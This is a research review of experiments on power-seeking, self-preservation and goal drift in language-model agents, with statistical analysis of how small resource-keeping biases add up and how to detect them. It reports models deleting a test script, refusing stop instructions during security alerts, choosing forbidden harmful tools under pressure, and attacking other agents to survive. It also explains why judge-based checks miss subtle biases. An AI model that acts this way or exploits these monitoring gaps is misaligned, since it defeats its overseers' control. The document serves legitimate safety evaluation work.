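The experiment closest to the server agent is the benchmark in *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026). It put models in charge of a simulated Linux computer and tested whether they gained resources, avoided oversight or resisted termination beyond what the task needed. Each run had ten tasks in a row, such as configuring remote access or finding the process that used the most processor time, with up to 25 turns per task. The conversation and the computer carried over between tasks, so the agent could in principle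 store tools for later. It could also see the names of all the tasks in the queue.

Seven models each did ten runs in four conditions, covering 2,800 tasks in total. In one condition, the agent received only the basic instructions. The other three added a warning that it would be terminated if it passed fewer than 70% of the tests, a notice that someone would review its work for shortcuts, or both.

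Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the seven models, was also the judge. It read the record of each run, including its own, and decided whether the agent had sought power. It flagged 1.82% of the tasks. The average score for resource acquisition was 0.87%, compared with 2.38% for unauthorised changes to the environment and less than 0.4% each for self-preservation, increased autonomy and concealment. The score for environmental changes alone exceeds the overall rate, so the 0.87% can't be read as a share of the 1.82%. GPT-5 mini scored highest on resource acquisition, at 3.7%, although the judge flagged it for power-seeking overall in only 0.8% of tasks.

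People then checked the judge's work. They agreed with 40 of its 51 flags and with every unflagged task they sampled, and the researchers assumed that it was also right about the unflagged tasks that nobody checked. The corrected rates were:

| Model | Corrected power-seeking rate |
|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 0.00% |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.28% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.78% |
| Grok 4 | 0.78% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.03% |
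| GPT-5.2 | 1.54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.56% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's high rate partly reflects confusion. After finishing a task, it often started the next one in the queue without instructions, guessing what to do from the task's name. Claude Opus 4.6 went back to repair earlier failures when its pass rate fell below the 70% threshold, and openly gave that as its reason. Threats didn't raise the average, however. The judge flagged 2.00% of tasks under the basic instructions and 1.00% under the threat of termination alone.

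Azarm and colleagues found other misbehaviour more often than power-seeking. GPT-5.2 deleted a test script after 15 turns of trouble with a server, and in about 40% of runs it refused to obey an instruction to stop in a genuine security alert. They did not count cheating on tests or refusing to stop as power-seeking.

The most interesting result for accumulation is that the judge flagged 8.7% of the tasks that took 16 to 20 turns, against 1.0% of those that took five or fewer. The link between length and misbehaviour held when the researchers compared attempts at the same task, so differences between tasks can't be the only explanation. But it was significant within only two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2, and more confusion on hard tasks might explain it for Gemini.

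A longer task also gives an agent more chances to do something that the judge will flag. If we assume that the short tasks averaged four turns, a rate of 1.0% is about 0.25% per turn. At that constant rate, an 18-turn task would have a 4.4% chance of being flagged. By this rough calculation, extra turns alone could account for about half of the 8.7%.

SysAdmin is decent evidence that these models rarely take resources in a way that an observer would object to, but it could easily miss a bias of two percentage points. The judges flagged too much at first, so the researchers revised the judging instructions until standard practice passed, including unnecessary use of administrator rights. Keeping a spare disk is also standard practice, so if the server agent kept 208 of 400 volumes, a judge reading the record would have no reason to object to any of them, and the agent would score 0%. To find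 the bias, someone would have to count the choices and compare the total with a reference rate.

The researchers also chose tasks in which seeking power offered some advantage without being necessary. That suits their purpose, but the options are not nearly tied when one of them helps. An agent could have an instrumental motive for a flagged action, and an unflagged run doesn't show what the agent does when extra resources bring no advantage. As a check, the researchers explicitly told Gemini 2.5 Pro to acquire privileges and expand its role. The judge flagged all 40 of those runs, which confirms that it can spot blatant cases.

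The result doesn't settle the direction of the bias either, because an agent would also pass every check if it deleted slightly more than an indifferent agent would.

### Pressure and scarcity

Two other experiments found much higher rates, under conditions further from a near-tie. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) contains 5,874 tasks in which an agent can choose a safe tool or a harmful one. Both tools would achieve the same result, and the instructions warn the agent against the harmful one. The tasks cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical weapons, and AI systems that copy themselves. The safe tool returns an error message when the agent calls it, and the researchers apply one of six kinds of pressure, such as a deadline, a shortage of resources or the prospect of more autonomy. Gemini 2.5 Pro used harmful tools in 79.0% of cases under pressure.

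Because the safe tool keeps failing, this mostly measures whether an agent will break a rule to finish its work. The effect of tool names is more relevant to storage. When the researchers gave the harmful tools innocent names but left their descriptions and the warnings unchanged, o4-mini's rate rose from 15.8% to 59.3%. For example, they changed "force privilege escalation for log access" to "enable direct log access mode". If an agent chose "retain volume" over "destroy volume", an investigator would need to swap the wording before concluding that the agent favours resources. Sehwag and colleagues also found that models' stated knowledge of safety rules poorly predicted their behaviour, so GPT-4o's sensible answer about keys and chests is less reassuring.

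Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed eight language models in a world based on Sugarscape, a classic simulation of creatures competing for food on a grid. An agent uses two units of energy to move and one to stand still, and it dies when it has none left. Agents can gather energy, share it, reproduce, or kill another agent and take its energy. The instructions described the world and the possible actions but did not include survival as a goal.

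When two agents started with 20 units of energy each and the world contained no more, GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials and the two Gemini models in 50%. The other five models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83.3% of trials. Calling the situation a game cut GPT-4o's attack rate to 16.7%. These percentages are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests only six trials per model, so the exact figures don't deserve much weight. In another test, the researchers told agents to fetch treasure. GPT-4o obeyed every time when the path was safe and 33% of the time when the path crossed lethal poison.

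An agent that needs energy to survive has an instrumental reason to seek it if it wants to survive, so its behaviour when energy is plentiful is more suggestive of a bias towards resources. In a world with plenty of energy, GPT-4.1 mini settled down once it had enough, but GPT-4o kept exploring. GPT-4o may have wanted more energy than it needed. But exploring uses twice as much energy as staying put, so the behaviour could equally reflect a preference for exploring, which would leave the agent with less energy.

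### Two tests of motive

An investigator could separate the motives by making the resource useless. The server agent would again choose between keeping and deleting a volume, but no remaining server could use the volume and no later task would need it. If the agent had kept volumes because they might help, the rate at which it keeps them should fall to the reference rate. If that rate stayed two points above the reference rate, the two points would count as intrinsic bias.

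The agent has to know that the volume is useless, and a message might not convince it. In SysAdmin, Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60% to 70% of the genuine security alerts as attempts to trick it. Letting the agent check for itself would be better, for instance by making the volume's format incompatible with every machine it can find.

As gwern's objection implies, one trial of this kind might not rule out a sensible rule of thumb, so the investigator could vary how useful the volume is and how plainly the agent can see this. Suppose the agent keeps 60% of volumes that have a one-in-ten chance of being needed, 53% when the chance is one in a hundred, and 52% when it is zero. Usefulness explains most of the 10-point gap between 60% and the reference rate of 50%, but not the last two points. If those two points disappear once the uselessness is impossible to overlook, gwern's account fits better,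 while Turner's fits better if they remain even when keeping the volume has a downside for the agent.

The other test compares choices during a run with choices at its last step, when spare resources can no longer help. Suppose the agent keeps 55% of volumes in the first nine tasks and 52% in the tenth, again with a reference rate of 50%. Three of the five percentage points of bias would then come from possible later use, and two would not. An agent that had learned only to maximise its score by the end of the run, as Shah expects, should have no bias at the last step beyond what the base model started with. Running the same test on the base model, as far as it can do the task, would show how much of the other two points came from training.

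SysAdmin would be convenient for testing this, because the agent can see how many tasks remain. But Azarm and colleagues gave every model the same tasks in the same order, so any difference in behaviour on the tenth task could come from the task itself. An investigator would have to shuffle the order, and the agent would have to believe that nothing followed the tenth task.

Either test would need about 9,800 choices in each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 52% at the usual 5% significance level. With 400 volumes in the final task, that means 25 runs per version if the choices are independent, and more if an agent's choices within a run resemble one another.

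No study found so far reports either test on choices about spare resources. In the last-step version, an agent that stops as soon as its work is done will leave every volume in place. This will look like a preference for keeping resources unless the software makes the agent choose whether to keep the volumes before it stops.

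## How small independent biases add up

In the simplest version of the argument, every near-tie concerns one unit of a resource, such as one storage volume, and no choice affects any other. An unbiased agent keeps the unit with probability 0.5, and a biased one keeps it with probability 0.5 + δ. After n choices, the biased agent has:

average excess = nδ

standard deviation ≈ √n / 2

The average excess is the extra chance of keeping one unit, multiplied by the number of choices. The standard deviation describes how far a single run typically is from the average. About two thirds of runs fall within one standard deviation, and about 95% within two. For one choice that keeps a unit with probability p, the variance (the standard deviation squared) is p(1 − p), which is almost exactly 1/4 when p is close to a half. The variances of independent choices add, so n choices have a variance of n/4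 and a standard deviation of √n/2.

The excess grows in proportion to n, but the spread grows only with its square root, so a constant bias eventually outgrows luck. For the server agent's invented bias of 0.02, the arithmetic gives:

| Near-ties | Average excess | Standard deviation | Chance of keeping fewer than half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 5 | 31% |
| 400 | 8 | 10 | 20% |
| 2,500 | 50 | 25 | 2% |
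| 10,000 | 200 | 50 | 0.003% |

The server agent keeps fewer than 200 of its 400 volumes on about one task in five, and someone who checked only one of those tasks might conclude that it prefers deleting them. After 25 tasks, or 10,000 choices, the expected number of extra volumes kept because of the bias is four times the standard deviation.

The average excess reaches two standard deviations when nδ = √n, or n = 1/δ². That takes 2,500 choices when δ is 0.02 and 10,000 when δ is 0.01. About half of all runs would still fall short of two standard deviations at that point. The tests of motive described earlier need more choices because they compare two measured rates and allow for runs that fall short by chance.

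An unbiased agent will rarely finish exactly at the halfway mark either. *Sampling; Random Walk* (Meyer and Lehman, 2003) gives the chance of exactly 50 heads in 100 flips of a fair coin as only about 8%, and an even split becomes less likely with more flips. After 10,000 choices, an unbiased agent is typically about 50 units above or below 5,000. If an investigator compared the server agent with a real unbiased agent instead of with the number 5,000, chance would affect both agents' totals, and the standard deviation of the difference would be about 71.

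Coins themselves have a small bias of this kind, toward the side that faced up before the flip. *Fair coins tend to land on the same side they started* (Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues, 2023) showed this with 350,757 flips. By the formula above, that many flips would put a bias of only 0.0017 at two standard deviations, which is too small for people to have seen in centuries of flipping coins.

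### Holdings that grow without a bias

A serious objection is that the bias explains little of the agent's storage if the agent never releases anything. After 10,000 choices, an unbiased agent would hold 5,000 volumes and the biased agent 5,200, so the bias explains less than 4% of the biased agent's storage. The proportion is the same after a million choices, when the two agents would hold 500,000 and 520,000.

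Having 5,200 idle volumes would be a problem for an administrator, but removing the bias would leave 96% of them in place. They would accumulate mainly because keeping a volume is free and nobody has told the agent to delete it. In this version of the example, the small-bias argument correctly predicts a large accumulation but is mostly wrong about the cause.

The objection is much weaker for resources that an unbiased agent rarely takes, such as access rights, than for those it often takes, such as spare disks. If an unbiased agent takes the resource with probability r, the bias accounts for δ/(r + δ) of the total. With r at 50%, that is the 4% above. But an agent with ordinary professional caution might keep an administrator's password only 0.1% of the time, and the biased agent would then keep it 2.1% of the time. After 10,000 choices, the cautious agent would hold about 10 passwords and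 the biased one about 210, so the bias would account for 95% of the biased agent's passwords. The standard deviation is also smaller, at about 14, and the excess reaches two standard deviations after roughly 206 choices instead of 2,500.

The objection is also weaker when each choice can reduce the agent's holdings. Suppose an agent manages a pool of rented servers, and each near-tie is between renting one more and giving one back. With a bias of δ = 0.02, it gains a server with probability 0.52 and loses one with probability 0.48, for an average gain of 0.04, or 2δ, per choice. After 10,000 choices the total has changed by 400 ± 100, compared with 0 ± 100 for an unbiased agent, so the bias accounts for all of the average change.

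Switching from "keep or delete" to "gain or lose" choices doubles both the average excess and the standard deviation, so the average excess is still four standard deviations and the bias is no easier to see.

An agent can't hold fewer than zero servers, so an agent with none has nothing to give back. If it stays at zero until it next rents one, an unbiased agent that starts with nothing will hold about 80 servers on average after 10,000 choices, because the limit at zero blocks some of its losses and none of its gains. The biased agent will hold about 412, so the bias explains about 80% of its total, a much larger share than for the volumes.

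### Gambler's ruin

Sometimes zero is the end. An agent that pays for its own computing power from a fixed budget might shut down when the money runs out. Mathematicians have studied this situation since the 1650s, although the name "gambler's ruin" came later. A gambler bets one unit at a time until reaching a target or going broke. LibreTexts' *Gambler's Ruin* sets it up as a walk that moves up one step with probability p and down one with probability q = 1 − p. If the gambler starts with z units and aims for T, the chance of reaching T before 0 is:

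z / T, if p = q

(1 − (q/p)^z) / (1 − (q/p)^T), otherwise

With a target of 100 units, the formulas give the following chances:

| Starting units | δ = −0.02 | δ = 0 | δ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003% | 1% | 8% |
| 10 | 0.04% | 10% | 55% |
| 50 | 2% | 50% | 98% |

Two percentage points of bias therefore raise the chance of success from 10% to about 55% for an agent that starts with 10 units. The walk ends after an average of 900 choices for the unbiased agent and about 1,130 for the biased one, both far fewer than the 2,500 at which the simple excess reaches two standard deviations. The effect is so large because the bias makes the agent less likely to lose what it has already gained. An unbiased agent that has climbed to 50 units is still as likely to run out as to reach 100, whereas a biased agent at 50 is almost certain to get there.

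Casinos rely on the same effect. Meyer (2013) calculates in *Gambler's Ruin* that in a fair game, someone who starts with $500 and bets $1 at a time has a five-in-six chance of reaching $600 before going broke. A bet on red at an American roulette wheel wins 18 times in 38, so δ is about −0.026. Course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare show that the chance of coming out $100 ahead is then less than 1 in 37,648, however much money the gambler starts with.

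The formula implies that anyone who looks only at successful agents will overestimate how common the bias is. Suppose a company starts 1,000 biased and 1,000 unbiased agents with 10 units each. About 550 of the biased agents and 100 of the unbiased ones reach 100 units. Biased agents then make up about 85% of those that reach 100 units, up from half at the start, although no training favoured the bias. This wouldn't apply to an agent whose owner tops up the budget whenever it runs low.

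Real agents can also go broke for reasons unrelated to near-ties. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, describes Vending-Bench, a test in which an agent manages a simulated vending-machine business in runs that can exceed 20 million tokens. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it fell into a loop of bad decisions and rarely recovered. The collapses had no clear connection to how much of the model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) was filled. A steadily growing business can therefore fail in a way that independent coin flips would almost never produce, so the 55% probably overstates any real agent's chance of survival.

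### Why noisy choices can still have a consistent total

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether AI models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving inconsistently, like "a hot mess". Their answer seems at first to count against any argument that depends on a steady bias. They gave each model the same task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

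error = bias² + variance

Here "bias" is how far the model's average result is from the correct one, and "variance" is how much its results scatter around that average. The main measure, "error-incoherence", is variance divided by error. It ranges from 0, if the model makes the same mistake every time, to 1, if its mistakes have no consistent direction.

Hägele and colleagues tested agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems in which automated tests check the agent's code. Each run had a limit of 250 messages and one hour. If the code passes a test in 27 of 30 runs, the average result is 0.9 against a target of 1. The squared bias is 0.01 and the variance is 0.09, so the incoherence is 0.9. If the code passes in only 3 runs, the squared bias is 0.81, the variance is still 0.09, and the incoherence is 0.1. The incoherence for a single test therefore equals its pass rate.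 Over many tests, the incoherence is high when most failures occur on tests that the agent usually passes.

Incoherence rose with the number of actions. This was partly because harder tasks take longer, so the researchers also split each task's runs at the median number of actions. Errors in the longer runs were much more incoherent than those in the shorter runs, although the scores were similar. The same pattern appeared on multiple-choice science questions when models reasoned for longer.

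The results for larger models were less consistent. Within the Qwen3 family, errors on easy general-knowledge questions became less incoherent as models grew, while errors on the hardest questions became more incoherent, though that trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models, with about 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance. However, each model always took the same path from a given starting point, so the variance came from differences between starting points rather than chance.

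In the LessWrong post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, RobertM objected that the results on model size were mixed at best. For example, incoherence fell with size in Google's Gemma 3 models on four of five groups of questions. In a revised summary, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship with model size inconsistent and say their "most robust finding" is that variance dominates on long tasks.

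Even that finding is hard to interpret. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that some questions have more answers that a long argument can justify, in which case the pattern comes from the questions and would appear with any model. *Coherence Collapse* (2026) examined 914 failures by coding agents and found coherence collapse in 63.7% of the longest quarter of runs, compared with 21.7% of the shortest. But some of those agents probably ran for longer because they were already struggling. In about a tenth of the failures, the agent wrote a nearly correct fix and then spoiled it, and this was equally common in short and long runs.

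Even if the finding is right and errors on long tasks are mostly variance, a small bias towards resources could still matter. If each of the server agent's choices scores 1 for keeping the volume and 0 for deleting it, and error is measured from the reference rate of 0.5, the squared bias is 0.02², or 0.0004, and the variance is 0.2496. Variance makes up 99.8% of the squared error, so anyone who examined one choice at a time would conclude that the agent's errors were almost entirely random.

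Over 10,000 independent choices, the biases add up to 200, which contributes 200², or 40,000, to the squared error of the total. The variances add up to 2,496, so bias makes up about 94% of the squared error. The two parts are equal after about 624 choices, when the average excess and the standard deviation are both about 12.5.

Hägele and colleagues found a similar effect when they collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each of their science questions and averaged them in groups of up to 32. The variance fell in inverse proportion to the size of the group, and the bias stayed the same. They considered this method impractical for most agents, because an agent usually can't undo its actions and try again. But thousands of separate near-tie choices by an agent have much the same effect without deliberate averaging, because the random variation largely cancels out and the bias remains.

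RobertM made a related point by imagining an AI model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Such a model would count as extremely incoherent, and he asked why that should reassure anyone. Under the additive model, the squared total bias would match the total variance only after a billion independent choices, or after a thousand if he meant 0.000001 to be the squared bias. The server agent is a better example for his argument.

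In the comments on *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a member of the research team replied that such a model would be in a much better position, because any unwanted goal it pursued wouldn't be consistent between runs or over time. This is wrong for the server agent, whose bias is the same in every run and at every step but is hard to see in a small sample. A high share of variance shows that the noise is large compared with the bias, but it doesn't show that the bias changes direction.

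The experiments raise a difficulty for the additive model. If long tasks were sums of independent choices with a constant bias, the share of variance should fall as runs get longer, from 99.8% after one choice to 6% after 10,000. Hägele and colleagues found that it rises. One likely reason is that a single bad edit can make the code fail no matter how good the others were, so test results aren't a sum of the edits. Training also reduces the bias in the agent's results by pushing it towards passing the tests, but has little effect on near-ties. Another possible reason is that choices within a run aren't independent. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) warns that a confused agent tends to stay confused, which would make the true spread wider than √n/2.

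So the paper gives good reason to expect long runs to be erratic, but little evidence about whether they leave the agent with more resources. Another team member conceded in the same discussion that they had measured how consistent a model's errors are across repeated runs, and hadn't studied whether errors within one run go in the same direction. Someone could get part of the missing evidence from the SWE-bench runs by counting the files and processes that each of the 30 runs of a task leaves behind, then comparing the average with what an indifferent agent would leave.

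### How much evidence one choice gives

The same arithmetic determines how much an observer learns from each choice. Suppose an investigator wants to know whether an agent keeps 52% of volumes or 50%. A kept volume is 0.52/0.50, or 1.04, times as likely if the agent is biased. A deleted volume is 0.48/0.50, or 0.96, times as likely. The investigator multiplies these ratios together over the whole run, which is the same as adding their logarithms. If the agent really is biased, the average logarithm per choice is:

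0.52 × ln(1.04) + 0.48 × ln(0.96) ≈ 0.0008

This average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how different one probability distribution is from another. (Hägele and colleagues used it to separate bias from variance on multiple-choice questions.) For an agent that takes the resource with probability p when the reference rate is r, it is:

D = p × ln(p/r) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − r))

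If r = 1/2 and p = 1/2 + δ, the ratios inside the logarithms are 1 + 2δ and 1 − 2δ. When δ is small, their logarithms are approximately 2δ − 2δ² and −2δ − 2δ². Weighting these by p and 1 − p and adding them gives 4δ² − 2δ², so D ≈ 2δ².

Evidence is measured in nats, and one nat multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.7. Each choice by the server agent provides 0.0008 nats on average, which changes the odds by less than a tenth of one percent. A task with 400 near-ties provides about 0.32 nats, enough to turn even odds into about 1.4 to 1. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 takes roughly 3,700 choices. After 10,000 choices the average is 8 nats, or about 3,000 to 1, but the standard deviation is 4 nats, so one run might give odds of 55 to 1 and another 160,000 to 1.

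The evidence from each choice depends on the square of the bias, so an agent with half the bias provides a quarter as much evidence per choice. It would gain half as many extra volumes over the same run, but an observer would need four times as many choices to be equally sure of the bias. By then, the agent would have gained twice as many extra volumes as the more biased agent had when its bias was detected.

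A bias is much easier for an observer to detect when the reference rate is low. In the password example, where a cautious agent keeps 0.1% of passwords and the biased agent keeps 2.1%, each choice provides about 0.044 nats of evidence, about 55 times as much as a choice about a storage volume. About 70 choices would be enough to reach odds of 20 to 1.

These figures all depend on the investigator knowing the reference rate. If the true rate were 52%, an investigator who assumed 50% would accumulate the same 8 nats of evidence against an unbiased agent.

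## When earlier choices shape later ones

Two choices are independent if the outcome of one doesn't change the odds for the other. The spread of √n/2 depends on this assumption, which may fail on a long run for two reasons. One is a shared cause: something that stays the same throughout the run, such as the wording of the instructions, can push every choice in the same direction. The other is feedback. An agent reads its record so far before each action, so its decision about the 17th volume can affect its decision about the 18th. (Holdings can also make further gains easier, which is a separate effect.)

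### A shared cause

Suppose the menu lists "keep" first in half of the server agent's runs and "delete" first in the other half. The agent keeps 57% of volumes with one menu and 47% with the other, while an agent with no preference for resources would keep 55% and 45%. The bias is still 0.02, and over 400 near-ties the agent still keeps eight extra volumes on average. But its total is now usually near 228 or near 188, so the spread is wider:

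standard deviation ≈ (√n / 2) × √(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between any two choices in the same run. It is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always match. In the menu example it is about 0.01. The formula gives these standard deviations:

| Correlation | 400 near-ties (average excess 8) | 10,000 near-ties (average excess 200) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 50 |
| 0.01 | 22 | 502 |
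| 0.1 | 64 | 1,582 |
| 1 | 200 | 5,000 |

Over 10,000 near-ties, even a correlation of 0.01 between choices makes the spread ten times as wide as it would be if they were independent. In a long run, the spread then grows in proportion to n, as the average excess does, so the ratio of the excess to the spread levels off at 2δ/√ρ. For the server agent, that is 0.4 standard deviations, however long the run. The average excess can reach two standard deviations within a single run only if ρ is below δ², or 0.0004, which means the choices must be almost uncorrelated.

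At the other extreme, every choice in a run goes the same way. The agent keeps all 400 volumes in 52% of runs and none in the other 48%. The average is still 208, but the standard deviation is about n/2, or 200. A run that ends with 400 spare volumes is almost no evidence of bias, because an unbiased agent would produce one half the time. Detecting the bias takes many runs, because each run counts as a single choice. The average excess would equal two standard deviations of the average only after 2,500 runs, which contain a million near-ties.

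Comparing runs helps only if the shared cause differs between them. If every run used the menu with "keep" first, the agent would keep 57% of volumes in each, and more runs would only make an investigator more confident in the wrong δ. Mehta and Datta (2026) warn of a similar problem with accuracy in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, where repeated runs can agree closely even when all are wrong.

### Feedback from the record

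Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, measured how strongly one action predicts the next in about 7,000 runs, in which 22 models attempted 108 tasks with software tools. For each task, Lee listed the tools that more than half of the successful runs had used. After an agent called a tool that wasn't on the list, its next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be off the list too.

If each of the server agent's choices depended this strongly on the one before, the standard deviation over 10,000 near-ties would rise by only about a quarter, from 50 to 63. The influence of a choice fades quickly, to about 5% two choices later and less than 0.1% after five. The average excess would still reach two standard deviations, but after about 4,000 choices instead of 2,500.

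Feedback does more damage if it lasts. Pólya's urn is a standard model of this. The urn starts with 52 balls marked "keep" and 48 marked "delete". For each volume, the agent draws a ball, keeps or deletes the volume accordingly, and puts the ball back with another of the same kind. Early luck shifts the odds for the rest of the run. The correlation between any two choices is 1/101, almost the same as in the menu example.

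A shared cause could also produce this pattern of choices. For example, an agent might ignore its record but start each run with a different fixed rate, typically within five points of 52%. Investigators therefore can't always distinguish feedback from a shared cause by counting choices. They need an experiment that changes only the record.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested how a model's earlier errors affect its later accuracy. Models looked up numbers and kept a running total over many turns, with their earlier answers replaced by a history containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Larger models were no less affected, but models that reasoned before answering were generally less affected. The experiment shows that the record itself can change what a model does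 next, though it tested arithmetic errors rather than choices between nearly equal options.

Runs of the same task also diverge early. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports that repeated runs first differed within the first 1% of their length, and that the least random setting delayed this but did not prevent it. The timing varies by model. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), runs had diverged by the second step on 50.5% of tasks for Llama, but on only 4% to 6% for Claude and GPT-5. The differences that decided success seem to come later, since Lee found no clear gap between successful and failed runs in the first half. That suggests feedback more than a shared cause, because a shared cause of failure should affect a run from the start.

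An early choice can also make a later choice matter when its options would otherwise have been nearly tied. *Clarification Is Not Correction* (2026) gave two models the same information in different orders. Both models succeeded less often when the task was ambiguous at first and became clear later. The drop was largest in coding, because the rest of the program comes to depend on an early assumption. The server agent might attach a spare volume while its instructions were unclear, then write scripts that use it. If it later learned that nobody needed the volume, deleting it would break the scripts.

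### When feedback enlarges the bias

In the examples so far, correlation widens the spread but leaves the average excess at eight. Feedback can also raise the average. Suppose the server agent makes its first 25 choices independently, then repeats whichever choice it has made more often. "Keep" leads after 25 choices in about 58% of runs. Those runs end with roughly 390 volumes and the others with roughly 10, for an average of about 230. The same initial bias now produces an average excess of about 30 volumes instead of eight.

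The later the agent settles on one option, the more reliably it favours resources. If it simply repeated its first choice, "keep" would win in 52% of runs. If it settled after 2,500 choices, "keep" would win in about 98%, because by then the bias would outweigh random variation.

Feedback can also reduce a bias. *B-score* (2025) found that models asked repeatedly for a random answer chose much more evenly when they could see their earlier answers. A server agent that balanced its record this way would hold close to 200 volumes, and its bias would largely disappear. Whether a model repeats its earlier choices or balances them seems to depend on how it interprets the task.

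### Two planets with equal odds

The clearest measurements of models repeating a choice when the options are equally good come from a two-armed bandit, a psychology task in which a player repeatedly chooses between two options with unknown chances of a reward. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) told DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5 that they were space explorers looking for gold on Planet X or Planet Y. Before each trip, the model read a list of its earlier trips and their results, then answered with one letter. In the main condition, each planet had a 25% chance of yielding gold. Each model completed 200 runs of 100 trips at each of four settings for the randomness of its output.

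At the strictest setting, 97% of DeepSeek's runs were lopsided, with at least 80 of the 100 trips going to the same planet, compared with 95% for Gemini-2.5 and 90% for GPT-4.1. Independent choices at even odds would produce a lopsided run about one time in a billion. Favoring one planet didn't reduce how much gold the models found, which was about 25 times per run, as it would have been with any strategy.

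Nearly all of this is invisible in the averages. Gemini-2.5 leaned most towards X, yet its average share was only 0.61, with a standard deviation of 0.44 across runs. The standard deviation would be about 0.05 if choices were independent and 0.49 if every run went entirely to one planet. By the formula above, the correlation between two of Gemini's choices in the same run was about 0.8. At a slightly more random setting, DeepSeek's average share was exactly 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.45, so the average alone would show no bias.

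Nearly every run began with a trip to X. Three in four of these trips failed, which presumably explains why the agent settled on Y in so many runs.

To explain the pattern, Wang and colleagues fitted a standard model of learning from rewards:

new value = old value + A × (result − old value)

chance of choosing Y = 1 / (1 + exp(−τ × (value of Y − value of X)))

A is the learning rate, and τ determines how consistently the player chooses the option with the higher value. The fitted learning rates were low, at 0.09 to 0.22, and τ was almost exactly 5, the highest value the researchers allowed. They describe this as slow learning with near-deterministic choice. Once an early find makes one planet look slightly better, the model keeps going back to it, and later failures barely change its estimate of that planet.

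The fitted numbers don't seem to explain how rarely the models switched planets. If gold counts as 1 and nothing as 0, a planet that yields gold a quarter of the time has a value of about 0.25. With τ at 5 and the other planet still at 0, the formula gives a 78% chance of returning to the first, so the model should switch more than one time in five. But DeepSeek and Gemini-2.5 switched after only 3% of failed trips at the strictest setting. The true τ may be far above 5, or the models may tend to repeat a letter whether or not it yielded gold. Wang and colleagues argue that the high τ is genuine, but they also propose adding a term for repetition.

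A spare storage volume on an idle server rarely produces a result that an agent could learn from. Learning from rewards therefore wouldn't fix the agent's storage choices in place, but a tendency to repeat its earlier choices would.

More randomness helped only a little, and the standard deviation was still 0.36 for Gemini-2.5 and 0.37 for DeepSeek at the most random setting. When one planet gave a reward 75% of the time and the other 25%, all three models chose the better one on at least 95% of trips at the strictest setting, so their repetition did little harm where the options differed.

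The task differs greatly from server maintenance. The models could write only one letter, so they couldn't write out any reasoning. The instructions always named X before Y, and the record contained only earlier trips, whereas an agent's choices about storage might be hundreds of steps apart. Choosing one planet over the other didn't give the model more resources. The experiment is good evidence that near-tie choices can be strongly correlated, but the 0.8 shouldn't be applied to a working agent.

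### Goal drift in a trading simulation

In an older experiment with much longer records, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied "goal drift", in which an agent gradually departs from the goal it was given. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which all date from 2024, so the results are now mostly of historical interest. Each model managed the investments of a fictional hedge fund, with instructions either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it held. The available stocks forced a choice between profit and low emissions.

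In one set of tests, agents were told either to maximise profit or to minimise emissions, and then received news articles and emails that pushed them towards the other goal for 30 simulated quarters. The researchers scored "drift through actions" by comparing each agent with a baseline run without pressure. For example, if the baseline agent put 80% of its budget into stocks that suited its goal and the pressured agent put in 60%, the score was 0.2. They averaged the scores over 20 random seeds, which varied the messages. When the instructions simply stated the goal, agents told to maximise profit drifted more, with scores from 0.51 to 0.93, than agents told to minimise emissions, with scores from 0.25 to 0.37. Telling the agents to ignore everything except their goal reduced the drift significantly.

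The other tests bear more directly on holdings. The agent first had to maximise profit until the fund reached $5 billion, then switch to minimising emissions and sell its high-emission stocks. Arike and colleagues also scored "drift through inaction", the extra share of the portfolio still in high-emission stocks at the end. This was consistently higher than drift through actions. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for instance, bought almost only the right stocks after the switch, but the longer it had pursued profit, the more high-emission stocks it failed to sell. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted through its purchases in 240 runs, and it drifted only slightly through inaction.

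These agents failed to give up stocks that they had been explicitly told to sell. An agent holding volumes that cost it nothing, with no instruction to release them, would have even less reason to do so. But the stocks were left over from an earlier assignment, so the result doesn't show a preference for resources.

Arike and colleagues suspected that the agents were copying patterns in their own records, and tested this in several ways:

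- They replaced the profit phase with one long message that repeated a single token. Drift was much lower in nearly every case, so the length of the record alone wasn't the main cause.
- They replaced the agent's earlier replies with random strings. The more of these the record contained, the more the agent drifted.
- They emptied the record but left the portfolio in place. Drift no longer rose with the length of the profit phase, so a large and complicated portfolio wasn't the cause either.

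The random strings are weaker evidence than they appear, because an agent that copied gibberish couldn't call the trading tools at all and would get the maximum score without having adopted another goal. Most of the correlations between this test and the original drift weren't statistically significant, and the researchers call the result only suggestive.

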